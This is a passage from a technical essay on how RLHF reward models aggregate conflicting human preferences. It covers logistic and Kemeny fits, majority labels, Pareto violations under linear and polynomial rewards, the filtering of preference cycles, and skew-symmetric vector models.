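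The reversal occurs at w = 4 under each of the first four loss functions. Equal rewards minimise a convex loss function with a nonzero slope at a gap of zero only if each response has as many wins as losses. Response a has 9 + 4w wins and 1 + 6w losses, which are equal only at w = 4.

### Counting disagreements

The last penalty in the table ignores the size of the gap, so the total is the number of labels that the ranking contradicts. The Kemeny rule chooses a ranking that minimizes this total. In the three-response example, the rankings (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) each contradict 11 labels, while the logistic fit's ranking (a, c, b) contradicts 13.

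If the majorities are consistent, the Kemeny rule returns their ranking however unevenly the developer samples the pairs, because that ranking minimises the disagreements on every pair at once. If the majorities form a cycle, the result depends on how many labels each pair has. With w times as many labels on b–c and c–a as on a–b, the rankings a, b, c and c, a, b each contradict 1 + 10w labels, and b, c, a contradicts 9 + 8w. The ranking b, c, a wins when w is above 4, which is the same threshold as with the logistic loss.

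Minimising the count is a hard graph problem. Each pair gives an arrow from the majority winner to the loser, with a weight equal to the winning margin. The example has arrows of weight 8 from a to b, 2 from b to c, and 2 from c to a. A ranking has to contradict enough arrows to break every cycle, and the best ranking contradicts the set with the smallest total weight. Here, dropping either arrow of weight 2 is enough. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the number of responses, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from overlapping cycles. Dropping one arrow can break many of them, so choosing the lightest arrow in each cycle may not give the smallest total weight.

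This is barely an obstacle for the responses to a single prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote a description of OpenAI's data collection in which labellers saw between four and nine responses per prompt. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all quickly. A neural network is harder to fit, because the same parameters produce the rewards for every prompt. The count also changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and gradient descent can't be used to minimize it.

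### Convex substitutes

The usual approach is to minimise a convex loss and hope that its minimiser also has few disagreements. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) examines when this works. It defines a substitute loss as consistent if, with unlimited data, minimising it also minimises the weighted count of disagreements.

Their first result holds because the count is NP-hard to minimise. If a substitute were easy to minimise and always led to the best ranking, minimising it would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. So no such substitute exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) draws the same conclusion for every polynomial-time method based on a substitute loss.

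That result concerns the worst case, which might involve complicated cycles of preferences. The second result is more surprising because it covers a case where finding the best ranking is easy. Duchi and colleagues define a low-noise setting in which majorities are consistent and reinforce each other, so that if x beats y and y beats z, x's margin over z is at least the sum of x's margin over y and y's margin over z. They prove that even in this setting, pairwise losses built from a convex function of the reward gap, which include the logistic loss, can fail to find the best ranking.

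In a small example, one group of annotators gives 10 labels for x over y and 21 for x over z. Another group gives 1 label for y over z and 10 for z over x. The margins are 10 for x over y, 1 for y over z, and 11 for x over z, so the low-noise condition holds and x, y, z is the best ranking. But the logistic fit puts z about 1.5 above y, because it depends mainly on how each compares with x. Annotators preferred x to y every time, but preferred x to z only about two thirds of the time. Multiplying all the counts by a thousand would give the same rewards.

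The fitted ranking contradicts 11 of the 42 labels, only one more than the best ranking, so this failure does little harm. It also depends on some pairs having more labels than others. If every pair has the same number of labels, the logistic fit ranks responses by total wins, and in the low-noise setting that order is always right. To see why, suppose x beats y. Then x's margin against any third response is at least as good as y's. If the third response ranks above or below both, the low-noise condition makes x's margin against it better than y's by at least x's margin over y. If it ranks between them, x beats it and y loses to it. Since x also wins their own comparison, x has more total wins than y. A developer with low-noise preferences can therefore fix the problem by balancing the number of labels per pair. Consistent majorities without the low-noise condition are not enough for this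 to work, as Xing's example of uneven attention shows.

Duchi and colleagues also propose a substitute loss that works in the low-noise setting without balanced pairs. For each label, it takes the loser's reward minus the winner's, and it adds a penalty on large rewards. The fitted reward then increases with a response's wins minus its losses. In the example, these differences are 21 for x, −9 for y and −12 for z, which gives the right order. But the difference depends heavily on how often a response appears. A mediocre response that wins 55 comparisons out of 100 scores 10, while an excellent one that wins its only comparison scores 1. The logistic fit handles such cases much better when a reward function does describe the annotators, so I doubt many developers should switch.

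Mohri and Zhong note a separate difficulty with neural networks, which must give nearly equal rewards to some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms. Giving both responses in such a pair equal rewards achieves almost the lowest logistic loss the network can reach, but it fails to rank the preferred response first. They conclude that the loss guarantees nothing about ranking errors unless training enforces a margin between the rewards. Their proof puts all the data on one such pair and counts the tie as an error, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that ordinary training often fails. They also warn that a fixed margin would make networks create artificial differences between near-synonyms, so they suggest scaling the margin to the difference in meaning.

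In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) recommend combining several people's partial preferences about the same items before fitting, for example by averaging their comparisons and turning the averages into a score for each item. Some convex losses are consistent for such scores. This approach replaces the count of disagreements with a different target, so it avoids the hard problem instead of solving it. It also needs several judgements per prompt.

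### Replacing split votes with the majority label

A simple way to combine votes is to give each pair one label, the response that the majority prefers. Xiao and colleagues show that the logistic fit to these labels ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority (the Copeland rule). Every pair again has the same total weight, so the proof is the same as for the Borda order, with majority wins in place of individual ones.

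Ranking responses by their number of majority wins fixes the failures that arose when the majorities were consistent. In Xing's example of uneven attention, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so the ranking is A, B, C, as the majorities require. Any response that beats every other by majority has the most wins and therefore comes first. If every annotator ranks all the responses, the ranking also respects unanimous preferences, as the Borda count does. These results assume that each response can take any reward. Ge and colleagues show that linear rewards can still violate unanimous preferences.

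The number of labels per pair also stops affecting the result, as long as each majority is measured correctly. In the three-response example, every response has one majority win whatever w is, so all three tie. That removes the reversal at w = 4, but it also discards the margin of a's 9–1 win over b, the clearest preference in the data. With more responses, wins against those outside the cycle can break such a tie.

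Duplicate responses can also change the ranking under majority labels. Suppose the dataset contains two copies of c, and each gets half a win against the other. Then b has two majority wins, each copy of c has one and a half, and a has one. One extra copy is enough to put b first and a last, whereas the original vote counts required more than four copies of c in total. Majority labels protect against uneven numbers of votes but make the ranking more sensitive to which responses are in the dataset.

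With the new labels, the sizes of the rewards also no longer show whether annotators were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. A response that beats all the others by majority wins every comparison in the new labels, so raising its reward always lowers the loss, and the loss has no minimum. Adding a penalty on squared rewards gives the loss a minimum and preserves the order by majority wins, but the sizes of the rewards then depend on the penalty and on which responses beat which.

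Xiao and colleagues offer this result partly to explain why RLHF works well despite the theoretical objections. If each pair has exactly one label, that label is the majority label, so ordinary training is the same as majority-label training. Therefore, if the collected labels form a consistent ranking, the fitted reward model preserves it.

I find this only partly reassuring. The guarantee concerns the labels in the dataset, and when a population is split 60–40, a single label has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority. A reward model also shares its parameters across prompts. If it is trained on many similar prompts with one label each, it will tend to learn the average preference across them. That average reflects the split votes again, so the result is closer to the Borda count.

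Reliably identifying the majority preference on a pair can take many labels. For the observed majority to be right 95% of the time, a developer needs about 65 labels if the true split is 60–40 and about 1,700 if it is 52–48. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their proposal is that it needs many more labellers and much more data.

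## Linear and other restricted reward models

The Borda result, which guarantees that the fit respects unanimous preferences, assumes that each response can take any reward. Real reward models compute rewards from features, so raising one response's reward also changes the rewards of others. Under this restriction, minimising the logistic loss can reverse a preference that every annotator shares, even when each annotator's preferences perfectly match some reward function in the permitted class.

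### How few rankings a linear reward can produce

The number of rankings that a linear reward can produce depends only on the number of responses and features, provided the responses are in general position. General position means that their features have no special coincidences, such as three responses on a line. For ten responses, the counts are as follows.

| Features | Feasible rankings of ten responses | Share of all 3,628,800 |
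|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Less than 0.001% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Reward models built on language models have thousands of features, so a linear reward can usually produce any ranking of the responses to one prompt. The restriction matters because the same weights must apply to every prompt. If coin flips decide the labels on N comparisons whose feature differences are in general position, the probability that some weights fit all the labels is exactly one half when N is twice the number of features, and it falls quickly as N grows further. With 4,096 features, the probability is one half at 8,192 comparisons. Real labels are much more regular than coin flips, but they contain noise, so a linear reward is very unlikely to fit every label in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

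The linear program described earlier can test a whole ranking by comparing only responses that are adjacent in it, because the other comparisons follow from those. For example, the earlier annotator likes the medium-length response best, the short one next and the long one least, and length is the only feature. If we number the lengths 0, 1 and 2, the ranking is 1, 0, 2. With a weight w on length, the program requires w ≥ 1 so that response 1 beats response 0, and −2w ≥ 1 so that response 0 beats response 2, but no weight satisfies both.

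The two requirements conflict because the feature differences cancel. The winner's feature minus the loser's is 1 in the first comparison and −2 in the second, so twice the first difference plus the second is zero. In general, a set of comparisons is infeasible for linear rewards exactly when its differences can be multiplied by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that they sum to zero. The differences around a cycle always sum to zero, whatever the features are. Cycles are therefore infeasible for linear rewards, as they are for any reward function, but so are many sets of comparisons that contain no cycle.

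### Fitting an infeasible ranking by hand

The logistic loss still gives a definite answer for the ranking 1, 0, 2. With rewards of 0, w and 2w for responses 0, 1 and 2, the total loss over the three pairs is

log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(2w)) + log(1 + e^w).

The first term is for "1 over 0", the second for "0 over 2" and the third for "1 over 2". The derivative is zero when σ(w) + σ(2w) = 1/2. Substituting x = e^w gives 3x³ + x² + x = 1. The only positive solution is x ≈ 0.469, so w = ln x ≈ −0.76, the weight mentioned earlier.

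The fitted rewards are 0, −0.76 and −1.51, which give the order 0, 1, 2. This order matches two of the three pairs, the most possible with a linear reward, but it puts the annotator's favourite second. The loss is 1.73, compared with 2.08 for equal rewards. Repeating the same labels a thousand times would not change the fitted weight.

The fit is still the closest predictor in the class, as it was for unrestricted rewards, but it no longer matches each response's number of wins. The model predicts one win for response 1, which won both its comparisons, and 1.5 wins for response 0, which won one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the fit instead matches the winners' total feature value. The winners of the three comparisons have features of 1, 0 and 1, so their total is 2, as is the model's predicted total. With several features, the fit matches the total for each one. If every response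 has a feature of its own, these totals are the win counts, and the Borda result follows when every pair has the same number of labels, but this argument fails with fewer features.

A comparison also has more influence if its two responses are further apart in feature space. At w = 0, each label contributes a gradient equal in size to half its feature difference, so "0 over 2" contributes twice as much as either of the others. If the developer collected more than three labels for "1 over 0" and still one for each of the other pairs, the weight would become positive. The order would then be 2, 1, 0, with the annotator's least favourite response first, even though every label agreed with the same ranking.

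### Overturning a unanimous preference

In the example on a line, no linear reward could have matched the annotator. Ge and colleagues' main negative result, which doesn't require such an annotator, is that with linear rewards, a loss-based rule can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem treats the loss as a function of the loser's reward minus the winner's. It covers convex losses that somewhere fall below their value at zero and are either nondecreasing or strictly convex, including the logistic, exponential and hinge losses.

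Their construction starts with the same three responses, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of annotators rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them in reverse. The logistic fit gives a weight of about 0.47 to the first feature and zero to the second, so b's reward is exactly halfway between those of a and c. This is reasonable, since b wins half its comparisons.

The next step adds a near-copy of each response. Each copy has slightly less of the first feature than its original, and c′ also has more of the second, by an even smaller amount. The majority now rank the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the minority rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, so everyone prefers c′ to c. In the table's example, the copies have 0.1 less of the first feature and c′ has 0.05 more of the second.

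| Response | Features | Reward for the majority, weights (1, 3) | Reward for the minority, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted weights are about 0.42 and 0.09, which rank c above c′. The fitted model predicts that 49% of annotators prefer c′ to c, but all of them do, so this ranking violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority group's ranking is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair, yet the fit produces a different one.

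The two columns of rewards show that both input rankings are feasible, so infeasibility is not the cause. Because of a sign error, the published proof lists weights of (1, 1) for the majority group, which would rank c above c′. Weights of (1, 3) give the intended ranking, so the error does not affect the theorem.

In the wider sense, though, the pooled data are infeasible. Two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer a to c, but a Bradley–Terry reward that matched the first two shares would predict 80% for the third. If a linear reward matched all the pooled probabilities, the logistic fit would recover it, and its order would agree with every majority. So even when every individual ranking is feasible, a violation can occur only if no reward function in the class matches the pooled probabilities.

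### Why the fit gives up the pair that everyone agrees on

The responses c and c′ are so close together that ordering them correctly barely reduces the loss. Ranking c′ above c would require the second weight to be more than twice the first, which would worsen the fit to comparisons between the other responses, which are much farther apart. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains that disagreement limits the weights, so the fit favors comparisons that are frequent or between distant responses. The paper also shows that four responses are enough for a violation. Three responses that don't lie on a line are not enough, because two features allow any reward differences between them.

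An explicit limit on the weights can do the same thing to a single, perfectly consistent annotator. In one of a family of examples in the paper, the annotator's true weights are (0.5, 1) and the responses lie at a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), so the annotator ranks them a, c, b. Without a limit, the fit would get this order right. If the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.06), which gives a's two wins large margins but wrongly ranks b above c. Developers often penalise large weights for good reasons, but doing so can cause this kind of error.

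The fitted gap between c and c′ in the earlier example is only 0.04, but it can still matter because two responses can be close in feature space and far apart in value. Majority weights of (1, 102) make c′ better than c by 5, while a is better than b by only 1. These weights produce the same ranking as (1, 3), so the two cannot be distinguished from rankings alone.

The fifteen pairs in the example could also come from fifteen different prompts instead of six responses to one prompt, because with a linear reward the loss depends only on differences between feature vectors. The fitted reward can therefore contradict a preference that everyone shares on one prompt because of disagreements on the others. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and neither their theorem nor the example shows how often a trained reward model makes such an error.

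### Counting only majorities

One possible remedy is to fit the reward model to majority labels, which gives the Copeland order when rewards are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, this restores pairwise majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss that falls below its value at a zero gap. If a feasible ranking agrees with every majority, scaling up the weights that produce it brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, so its loss cannot get arbitrarily close to that limit.

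But every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority still fails Pareto optimality. The proof uses nine responses and four features. Eight of the responses lie at plus and minus one along each axis, and the ninth lies at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The ninth beats all the others by majority, but no linear reward can put it first, for the same reason as in the earlier example with seven responses, so the rule must rank some other response above it. For each response that the rule could rank above the ninth, there are five annotators with feasible rankings who produce the same majorities and all prefer the ninth to that response. The rule can't distinguish these groups of annotators, because it treats a majority of three to two the same as one of five to none.

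Replacing the convex loss with a count of contradicted labels gives the Kemeny rule. Ge and colleagues restrict this rule to linear rewards and find that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality. In their example, six annotators choose among 20 responses described by seven features. Their preferences imply seven inequalities between the feature weights. These inequalities form a cycle, so a linear reward has to break at least one. One inequality has the support of all six annotators but affects only one pair of responses, so breaking it adds six contradictions. Each of the others has the support of five annotators and affects three pairs, so breaking it adds a net 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 contradictions. The rule therefore breaks the unanimous inequality, because that adds the fewest contradictions.

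### A rule that satisfies both requirements

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only feasible rankings that agree with every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins. It then keeps that response in first place, fills second place in the same way, and continues down the list. For m responses, this requires solving at most about m² small linear programs. In the six-response example, the majority group's ranking is feasible and orders the responses by majority wins, so the rule returns it, with c′ above c.

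The rule has two further proven properties. A response that more than half of annotators rank first comes first in the output, and raising the winner in someone's ranking never makes it lose. For each pair of responses, the rule needs only which one the majority prefers and whether that preference is unanimous. Developers could estimate this by sampling, so annotators don't have to rank every response.

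These guarantees assume that each annotator's ranking is feasible. Under this assumption, at least one feasible ranking agrees with all the unanimous preferences, because any annotator's own ranking does. Without it, the rule may have no output. Consider again the responses at 0, 1 and 2, with one annotator who ranks them 1, 0, 2 and another who ranks them 1, 2, 0. Both prefer response 1 to the others, but no linear reward can put it first, so no linear rule can respect their unanimous preferences and the proposed rule has no output. Minimizing the logistic loss still gives a weight of zero, which ties all three responses. The remark that loss-based rules make sense for infeasible inputs therefore identifies a real advantage over the proposed replacement.

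The guarantees survive to different degrees when some inputs are infeasible:

- Pareto optimality holds whenever the rule has an output, because the definition requires it.
- Pairwise majority consistency holds in full. It applies only when the majority ranking is feasible, and that ranking then agrees with every unanimous preference, so the rule can return it.
- The guarantee that raising the winner doesn't hurt it also holds if the rule had an output before the change.
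- The guarantee for a majority's favourite can fail. If a third annotator ranks the responses 0, 1, 2, the only unanimous preference is for 1 over 2, and the rule returns 0, 1, 2, although two of the three annotators rank response 1 first.

Without the restriction to rankings that respect unanimous preferences, the rule produces an output for any data, but it then uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair and can violate Pareto optimality.

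Ge and colleagues also suggest inferring a full ranking for each annotator by fitting a weight vector to that person's answers. Every inferred ranking is then feasible, so the guarantees formally apply, but to the inferred rankings rather than to what people said. For the two annotators who both like response 1 best, the logistic fits give 0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0, both of which put response 1 second, so their shared preference is lost before the rule is applied.

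### More expressive reward models

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* tests whether a more flexible model solves the problems caused by restricting rewards to linear functions. It considers Constitutional AI, where a short list of written principles guides the comparisons, and treats each principle as a voter. Pareto violations matter more here than with large groups of annotators, who rarely agree unanimously. A violation could mean that a response gets a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

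The paper proves that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with only two features and three voters. In the proof, two voters care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second. Most of the responses form a sequence in which each has more of the first feature and much less of the second than the one before. A reward that decreases in both features fits these responses perfectly, because the second feature falls faster than the first rises. The proof uses enough responses that no other polynomial of the chosen degree fits as well. It then adds a response that is slightly better than an existing one on both features. All three voters prefer the new response, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

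The proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for polynomial rewards of degree d, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree ten. The theorem therefore provides a dataset on which the fit fails for each degree, but not a single dataset on which it fails for every degree. If the responses have distinct features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each of them any reward. Then, if everyone ranks all the responses, the Borda result applies and the fit again respects unanimous preferences.

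A second theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It shows that for any fixed width of at least two, Pareto violations can occur under some finite limit on the parameters, but it does not cover majority consistency. The construction uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10, and would use about 100 billion for a width of 4,096. Smaller datasets may also cause violations, but the proof gives no reason to expect this in a large network. The paper conjectures that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, if their size is fixed.

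### Balanced comparisons

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. With a linear reward and linear voters, only the difference between the two feature vectors matters in a comparison. The paper considers an idealised dataset in which these differences all have the same length and cover every direction uniformly. It proves that a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, then satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two voters have different directions. The result holds for every possible comparison, including those not in the data.

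The proof relies on symmetry. When all directions are equally common, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the voter's weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose every voter prefers to move in some direction and the fitted reward disagrees. Rotating the fitted weights towards that direction, without changing their length, can reduce their angle to every voter's weights and therefore every voter's loss, so the original weights could not have been the minimiser.

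Even when the directions are uniform, the fit can still overturn a unanimous preference if the lengths of the differences vary. In the paper's example, the lengths follow an ellipse, so differences along one axis are slightly longer. The same effect appeared on the line, where the comparison between 0 and 2 had twice the influence of the others. Developers could easily remove it by rescaling each feature difference to the same length before computing the loss. Balancing the directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more of them. With thousands of features, no real dataset comes close to covering every direction, and the paper leaves open how many comparisons would be enough.

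Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. Suppose one principle values only the first feature, another values only the second, and they have 51% and 49% of the votes. The first principle decides the majority on every comparison, so a consistent fit must ignore the second principle completely. But the fitted weights change gradually with the vote shares and are equal at 50–50, so a small lead can't shift all the weight to one principle. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* questions whether majority consistency is desirable in this situation, and with principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness it plainly isn't. An earlier version of the abstract claimed that uniform data recover the axiomatic guarantees in general, but the later version claims this only for Pareto optimality.

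### Blurred preferences and irreconcilable ones

Restricted features affect the size of the loss as well as the ranking. For any reward built on a given set of features, Dong and colleagues split the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that predicts every preference probability exactly, into two parts. Let p be the true probability that one response beats another. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the features can't tell apart from this one, and let σ(Δr) be the reward model's prediction. Then

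excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, σ(Δr)),

where KL(p, q) is the KL divergence from p to q. The first part, the embedding loss, measures what the features blur. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the reward function is from the blurred preferences. The split is exact because the reward model must make the same prediction for all the pairs that its features can't distinguish, so only their average p̃ matters to it. The same split holds for direct preference optimization.

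In their cycle of 2/3 majorities, the excess loss can be all embedding loss or all agreement cost, depending on which features the reward model uses. The three responses have binary features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a reward model that uses only the first feature gives the first and third responses the same reward. One of these beats the second response two thirds of the time and the other a third of the time, so the blurred probability is 1/2, as it is for every other pair. Equal rewards match the blurred preferences exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the excess loss is embedding loss. If the reward model uses both features, the embedding loss is zero and the cycle causes all the excess loss.

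The second feature changes the explanation for the loss but not the total loss or the best rewards. Dong and colleagues draw the two responses independently, so a third of the pairs consist of a response and itself, and the earlier figure of 0.057 nats per comparison becomes an average of 0.038.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. The bound is 1/18 of an average over triples of responses, where each triple contributes its squared cycle sum times a factor that is smaller when one of its preferences is nearly unanimous. For rewards within the theorem's limits, the bound in the example is 0.012 nats, about a third of the actual cost.

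Their experiments follow the same pattern. They embedded the jokes in Jester and the types of sushi in Sushi with pretrained text encoders, grouped items that the features didn't distinguish, and fitted one score per group. They did the same with MT-Bench, a set of human judgements on language models' answers in multi-turn conversations. On all three datasets, the agreement cost rose and the embedding loss fell as the features became more detailed. They report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and conclude that the richest features can be worse than simpler ones.

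Richer features do expose cycles, but the evidence doesn't show that they make the best fit worse. A reward model with more detailed features can still produce any reward that coarser features allow, by giving the same score to groups that the coarser features don't separate. So if the data stay the same, each set of features refines the previous one, and the model can give each group any score, the lowest possible total can't rise as the features get more detailed. The agreement cost can increase only if the embedding loss falls by at least as much. A minimum at an intermediate level of detail must therefore come from something else, such as unfinished optimisation or feature sets that don't refine one another. In the tests of direct preference optimization, the researchers kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so those totals weren't the lowest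 possible either.

The balance can also shift as the language model changes. Dong and colleagues study a process that repeatedly fits a reward and then makes high-reward responses more common, multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This process need not reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. It can converge only when every response the language model still produces has the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. In a synthetic test, the total excess loss increased over ten rounds. Their procedure omits the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. With that penalty, the process could converge before the reward becomes constant.

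## Alternatives to fitting one reward to the raw data

A developer who finds cycles in preference data can remove them before fitting a reward, or keep them and use a method that can represent them. The choice depends largely on whether the cycles are errors. Leximax Copeland changes the fitting rule but still outputs a single ranking, so it neither removes cycles from the data nor represents them.

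### Removing the cycles first

Filtering makes the most sense if there is one true ranking and most labels agree with it. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which cleans comparisons before using them to train a language model, argues that a wrong label then tends to lie on more cycles than a right one. For example, if a judge ranks 14 responses perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, its one wrong label lies on 12 three-way cycles, and each correct label lies on at most one. Removing the label that lies on the most cycles makes the data consistent.

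In Condorcet's population, the three majority preferences form a single cycle, so nothing marks any one of them as a mistake. A filter that drops any of them discards a preference that two thirds of annotators held.

The three-response example has the same difficulty. The rankings a, b, c and c, a, b each contradict 11 labels, the fewest possible, so a filter can't use the number of labels removed to choose between them. If it picks a, b, c, then a's 9–1 win over b becomes 9–0, and c's 6–4 win over a becomes a 4–0 loss. The remaining labels for each pair are unanimous, so the logistic loss no longer has a minimum, and anyone who sees only the filtered data will think the annotators agreed.

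Yu and colleagues tested filtering on language-model judges. They collected Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on the answers of 14 language models and looked for groups of answers linked by cycles. Within each group, they ordered the answers by number of wins and kept only the verdicts that agreed with this order. That left about 80% of the verdicts. They trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on all the verdicts, on the filtered ones, and on a random 80%.

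On answers from seven other language models, an average of 46.7% of responses were part of a cycle with the judge trained on filtered data, compared with 59.9% with the judge trained on everything and 60.1% with the one trained on the random subset. So the improvement came from which verdicts were removed, not from training on fewer of them.

It's less clear that the filtered judge was better. Its agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions in a test of about 650. The test also measured agreement with the majority of annotators, so the score wouldn't fall if the filter deleted a minority's real preferences.

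*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and infers that most cycles are noise. The improvements are evidence that filtering helps on those benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that the cycles are noise, because discarding genuine dissent could also raise the score if a benchmark rewards the consensus answer.

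*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a less drastic approach, which keeps the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly cyclic data and concentrates labelling on the comparisons that the current reward model fits poorly. It also uses two reward models to filter out or flip contradictory labels. Unlike deleting labels, collecting new ones can show whether a contradiction was a mistake. But extra labels on difficult pairs also change the weights in the fit, as the reversal at w = 4 showed. And a reward model can't represent a cycle, so using one to choose which labels to flip will tend to flip one step of a real cycle.

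Filtering also has nothing to work on in the usual RLHF dataset, with one pair of responses per prompt.

### Giving each response a vector

A preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability that annotators prefer one to the other. The simplest kind is a language model that reads both responses together. It can represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, while a reward model needs only 16. Its prediction may also change if the two responses are given in the opposite order.

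Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a number. With two coordinates, the score of response i against response j is

s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ,

and the predicted probability that i wins is σ(s(i, j)). Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the score, so the two predicted probabilities always add up to 1. A product with this property is called skew-symmetric.

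The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j, measured anticlockwise. Response i therefore beats j whenever j's vector is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. If three responses have vectors spaced a third of a turn apart, each response beats the next, as in rock–paper–scissors.

The vectors a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 2.20) and c = (0, −0.41) reproduce the three-response example. The score of a against b is 1 × 2.20 − 0 × (−1) = 2.20, which gives a 90% win rate. The scores of b against c and c against a are both 0.41, which gives a 60% win rate for each.

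The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), because the score is then rᵢ − rⱼ. With longer vectors, the score is the sum of the scores from several pairs of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough coordinates can match any finite table of log-odds. The full model also scales each pair of coordinates by an amount that depends on the prompt. It needs only one pass through the language model per response, and every comparison after that is simple arithmetic.

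### How much the vectors help

Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on each of four datasets of cyclic preferences, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. No reward function can score above 66.7% on whole three-way cycles, and three of the four Bradley–Terry scores were close to that limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore understate the reward model's performance when they describe it as random guessing.

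The researchers also created the cycles deliberately. They searched UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, for sets of three responses whose ratings would form a cycle if the researchers changed the criterion from pair to pair. For example, a might beat b on honesty, b might beat c on helpfulness, and c might beat a on honesty. On honesty alone, the order is c, a, b. The datasets contain between 216 and 363 such cases. The test used the training responses in new pairings. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that anyone has circular preferences over these responses.

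Results on ordinary benchmarks are more mixed. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best vector model built on the small Gemma-2B-it scored 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Each RewardBench prompt comes with one good and one bad response, so a reward function could in principle get every answer right. The improvement must come from something other than cycles in the test, perhaps a more flexible final layer.

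Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same two base models on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of several responses. The advantage nearly disappeared:

| Model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vectors, 2 coordinates | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| Vectors, 4 coordinates | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Reward plus 2 coordinates | 57.6% | 71.0% |

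The last row is their own hybrid model, which adds a reward difference to the skew-symmetric score:

s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + (the vector score of i against j).

A two-coordinate model can represent a cycle among a, b and c, or a fourth response d that beats all three, but not both. For d to beat all three, their vectors must lie within half a turn anticlockwise from d's. Within that half turn, each vector beats those further anticlockwise, so a, b and c can't form a cycle. Adding a reward removes this limitation, because the hybrid can give d a high reward and use the vectors to represent the cycle.

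In a synthetic test with a cycle and one dominant response, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% and then to 100%. We would expect this if the models learned the dominant response's three wins before the three comparisons in the cycle. The hybrid reached 75% sooner, and the two-coordinate vector model never learned the cycle.

On real benchmarks, the hybrid beat Bradley–Terry by 1.7 and 0.9 percentage points. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers, but with the Llama model it scored 74.5% on these (76 of 102) and Bradley–Terry scored 73.5% (75 of 102).

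The formula also doesn't cleanly separate the reward from the cycles. The vectors must average to zero for the vector part to contain only cyclic preferences. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector part probably included some of the ordinary ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the vector part to measure how cyclic the data are.

### Choosing a mixture of responses

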